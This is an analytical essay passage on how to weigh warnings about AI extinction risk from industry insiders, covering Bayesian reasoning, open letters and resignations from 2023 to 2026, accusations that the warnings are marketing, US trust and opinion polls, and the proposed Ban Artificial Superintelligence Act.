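People who work at AI companies have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't. This makes them reliable sources on what AI has done recently, but not necessarily on what it will do in ten years. Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts about AGI depend heavily on assumptions about history and technological change, subjects in which computer scientists have no special training. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. Yet he has said that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in mood, and that he is "mildly depressed".

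A warning is more convincing when several people give it, if they reached their views independently. When an executive at Meta warned in November 2026 that humanity could lose control of AI, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly both asked how many more such warnings it would take. But many of the people giving these warnings have worked together, read Bostrom and looked at the same test results, so later warnings add less evidence than earlier ones.

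A warning is also stronger evidence if the speaker would be unlikely to give it when there was no danger. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

chance of danger after the warning = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the chance the listener gave the danger beforehand, a is the chance that this speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, and b is the chance that they would give it anyway. Suppose a listener starts at 10%. An executive who likes publicity might give the warning with a probability of 80% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't, so hearing it raises the listener's estimate only to 13%. A researcher who would lose her job by speaking might do so with a probability of 20% if the danger is real and 2% if it isn't. Her warning raises the estimate to 53%. (All these figures are invented.)

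However, a costly warning shows that the speaker is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. It also matters how many people could have spoken. If a company has 5,000 employees and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of resigning in alarm over a harmless technology, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9995^5000 ≈ 92%

The news that *somebody* has resigned is therefore much weaker evidence than the resignation of a particular person whose judgement the listener already respected.

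### Warnings from 2023 to 2026

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the statement about extinction that Rethink Priorities asked Americans about. It is a single sentence and recommends no policy. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and said the alarm was loudest from "the developers who designed it". Fisher and Severini object that he presented the statement as the view of experts in general, although experts disagreed about whether AGI would be harmful or would arrive at all.

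People who sign the same text may also disagree. Two months before the extinction statement, FLI published a letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec contacted early signatories of that letter and found that relatively few of them thought AI was about to threaten humanity's existence. Others signed because they wanted to start a debate or thought companies were moving too fast.

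FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, as well as strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and so did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of the three companies who had signed in 2023 did not. They may have thought a ban unworkable, but the 2023 statement was also easier to sign because it required nothing of their companies.

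In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so his warning probably cost him money. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. Hubinger gave up less, but staying doesn't show that he was insincere, since someone who believes in a 10% risk may want to work on reducing it.

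According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), these warnings prompted *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right".

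Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's Superintelligence Labs, gave the warning that prompted Ansari and Kelly. On 22 November he wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports his argument that models began to excel at a mathematics contest for high-school students in December 2024 and have now nearly solved coding. Wang thinks they still lack practical knowledge and experiments, not intelligence. He considers AI research much easier than the hardest mathematics, so he expects models to automate it and then improve themselves.

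Wang was reacting to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody had checked the proof when Giella reported on Wang's post in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that the proof has passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians told Scientific American it was almost certainly valid.

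The proof is unusual evidence because mathematicians can verify it without trusting Anthropic or Meta. They can't verify Wang's conclusion about control in the same way. His claim that AI research is easier than the Riemann hypothesis is also open to doubt. As Karpathy argued, AI has improved most where a program can check its answers, as it often can in mathematics. Choosing which expensive experiment to run may therefore be harder for AI than proving the Riemann hypothesis, even if it is easier for people.

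Wang's post had more than 8 million views in half a day, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026). Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called the situation madness and wanted elected officials to stop the laboratories. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the post but pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in, according to Common Dreams. Wang had asked the industry for "meaningfully different actions" without naming any. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that superintelligence wasn't coming and that the real danger was "the technofascists".

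### Is it advertising?

Helen Toner told Congress in 2024 that people in public life often treat talk of AGI as either a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists at the AI companies regard AGI as "an entirely serious goal". People who suspect marketing mainly think either that a company calls its product dangerous to show customers and investors how powerful it is, or that it wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

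Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, gives an academic version of the first. He argues that institutes studying AI's dangers help the industry spread speculation, which the media then amplify. Much of this speculation, he says, comes from science fiction and quasi-religious hopes. An idea's origin doesn't show that it is false, but Grba also objects more directly that Bostrom describes what a superintelligence might do without explaining how it would come into being. Newport makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky.

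Wang's warning shows how hard it is to tell alarm from advertising. Lichtenberg reports that Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI, and that Mark Zuckerberg had promised investors "personal superintelligence" in January. The post appeared on a weekend when many people thought the AI bubble had burst. A sceptic could say that Wang was reassuring investors that the money would pay off, though warning that humanity may lose control is an odd way to reassure anyone, and he was praising a rival's product. The spending doesn't settle the matter either, because a company that expected superintelligence would spend the same amount.

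If the warnings are advertisements aimed at the public, they aren't working well, since most Americans expect AI to do them more harm than good. They might work better on investors, because investors can profit from a technology even if they fear it.

The investor Marc Andreessen made the second accusation in 2023. Fisher and Severini quote him dividing people who warn about AI into naive ideologues and "self-interested opportunists", whom he describes as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW, a public-affairs channel in Washington State, that capture and centralized control of AI are the biggest danger.

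Some rules would have this effect. If a safety audit cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. But a ban on superintelligence would hurt the largest companies most, since only they can afford to attempt it. A pause is harder to classify, because it would cost every frontier company money but might preserve the lead of whoever was ahead. Andreessen's accusation is therefore more plausible about licences and audits than about a ban. It also doesn't apply to professors with no shares in AI companies. Investors like Andreessen have a financial interest of their own in avoiding regulation.

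Speakers best answer both suspicions when they give something up to make their warnings. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google before he began to speak freely. Companies can also make sacrifices. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang defending Meta on the grounds that it had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that Zuckerberg wanted laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than have AI improve itself. The delay must have cost Meta some revenue, but serving customers is how Meta would hope to earn its money back.

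### Whom Americans trust

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% had confidence in tech leaders in November, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. In a summer poll for CNBC, described by Euronews (2026), most respondents distrusted each of nine well-known AI leaders. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, but 65% distrusted him.

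Americans might be expected to dismiss warnings from people they trust so little. Yet 73% of Quinnipiac's sample were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least

73 + 74 − 100 = 47%

were worried and distrusted the companies' leaders too. One explanation is that distrust gives people a reason to worry. Someone who thinks a chemical company is careless becomes more afraid of its factory, even if the first warning came from the company itself. Another is that people can distrust executives' motives while accepting that they know the technology. Quinnipiac's question didn't distinguish between honesty, competence and good intentions.

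People also think AI companies are trying to do some good. In a May poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78% said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace workers. But 71% said the companies were trying to bring about scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have said that the companies were seeking both power and these advances.

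People prefer scientists and regulators to companies when asked who should make decisions about AI. Respondents to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) ranked AI companies fourth among those who should determine how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. The institute had an interest in this result, but Quinnipiac also found broad support for independent safety standards. These findings don't show that people believe scientists more than executives about ASI, because someone can want independent oversight while thinking that the overseers know less than the companies.

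Scientists' statements can also change as people repeat them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told TVW that the median AI researcher in an AI Impacts survey saw something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey's medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and its questions also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their power.

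### Briefing lawmakers, and the bill to ban ASI

Legislators rely on testimony as much as other people do. Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, briefed more than 70 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures. She wrote that most of them knew AI mainly from occasionally using chatbots for simple tasks, and that very few were up to date on its risks. By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

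This supports the campaigners' first premise, at least for politicians. It also suggests that many of them had never considered the subject, rather than considered and rejected it. It is weaker evidence that the briefings changed minds, because politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who decline, and adding one's name to a campaign carries little risk. That risk also falls as more politicians sign, since nobody wants to be the only member of parliament worried about superintelligence.

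In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that it would ban developing and deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, according to The Blaze. After the November elections, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to adopt the ban, the pause and a moratorium on data centres.

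On 30 October Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Not all of them would support the bill, because its pause could also delay ordinary products that people want. Some Republicans may like the ban but dislike its sponsor. Another objection is foreign competition. Irtafax, a Ukrainian news site, reports that almost half of Trump's voters in the September poll for Politico thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

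The bill put the word "superintelligence" into American politics in Bostrom's sense only weeks before Trump used "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. By November, Common Dreams was explaining to readers that Wang didn't mean the president's "alternative word for artificial intelligence". Wang used both senses, warning about superintelligence in one post and in another praising Meta's role in the "SI Accords", a voluntary agreement on AI that companies had signed at the White House.

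### What moved opinion in 2026

Americans heard about lost jobs, new data centres, the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings from AI companies within a few months of each other. The best way to separate their effects is to compare the dates of repeated poll questions with the dates of the events. The break-in became public in July, and most of the prominent warnings came in September.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Source |
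|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | Quinnipiac |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac |
| The people leading AI don't represent my interests | 37% (April 2025) | 47% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac |
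| AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Reuters/Ipsos |

Opinion of AI became much worse between April 2025 and March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026), so neither the break-in nor the September warnings can have caused that change. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points while the share with no opinion fell by 7, which suggests that many people were forming a view for the first time. The same seems true of trust, since the share who thought AI's leaders represented their interests stayed at 5% while fewer people said they didn't know enough to answer.

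Gallup's survey also predates the September warnings, since its results appeared in July. Gallup (2026) describes the change as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes. In 2023, 40% saw more harm than good, so the 39% in 2026 was a return to an earlier level.

Fear for jobs rose most and is the most obvious candidate for the cause. According to Semafor, nearly eight in ten Gallup respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. But opinion of AI in education fell almost as far, and worry about schools doesn't follow from worry about work. People may have turned against AI in general and then answered every question about it more negatively. Most workers also weren't worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

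Disputes over data centres had also begun before the summer. In March, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and common reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard. It is unclear how much the disputes worsened opinion of AI in general, because people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to object to data centres.

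Quinnipiac's question about daily life shows no further decline between March and September, despite the break-in and the warnings. Those events may still have had an effect, since someone can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse. Pollsters asked several of the most relevant questions for the first time in September, when the warnings were already news. The Politico poll began on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, and Politico has no comparable figure from the week before, so the poll can't show the essay's effect.

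Politics may have mattered more than any single event. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The rise in fear of extinction is clearer than the one Reuters and Ipsos found, but only among liberals. Both groups could read about the same break-in and resignations, so the events alone don't explain the difference.

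Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found something similar in people's confidence that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while the overall figure stayed at about 46%. Trump returned to office between the two surveys and made AI one of his causes, which would have given Democrats and Republicans who take their cues from politicians reason to change their minds in opposite directions. The change came before Amodei or Coxon said anything. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

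American politics can't explain the overall level of worry, though. Public First asked the same questions for Politico in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Irtafax reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. People in all six had seen many of the same films and heard about the same American companies, but most of them couldn't vote in the midterms and didn't live near an American data centre.
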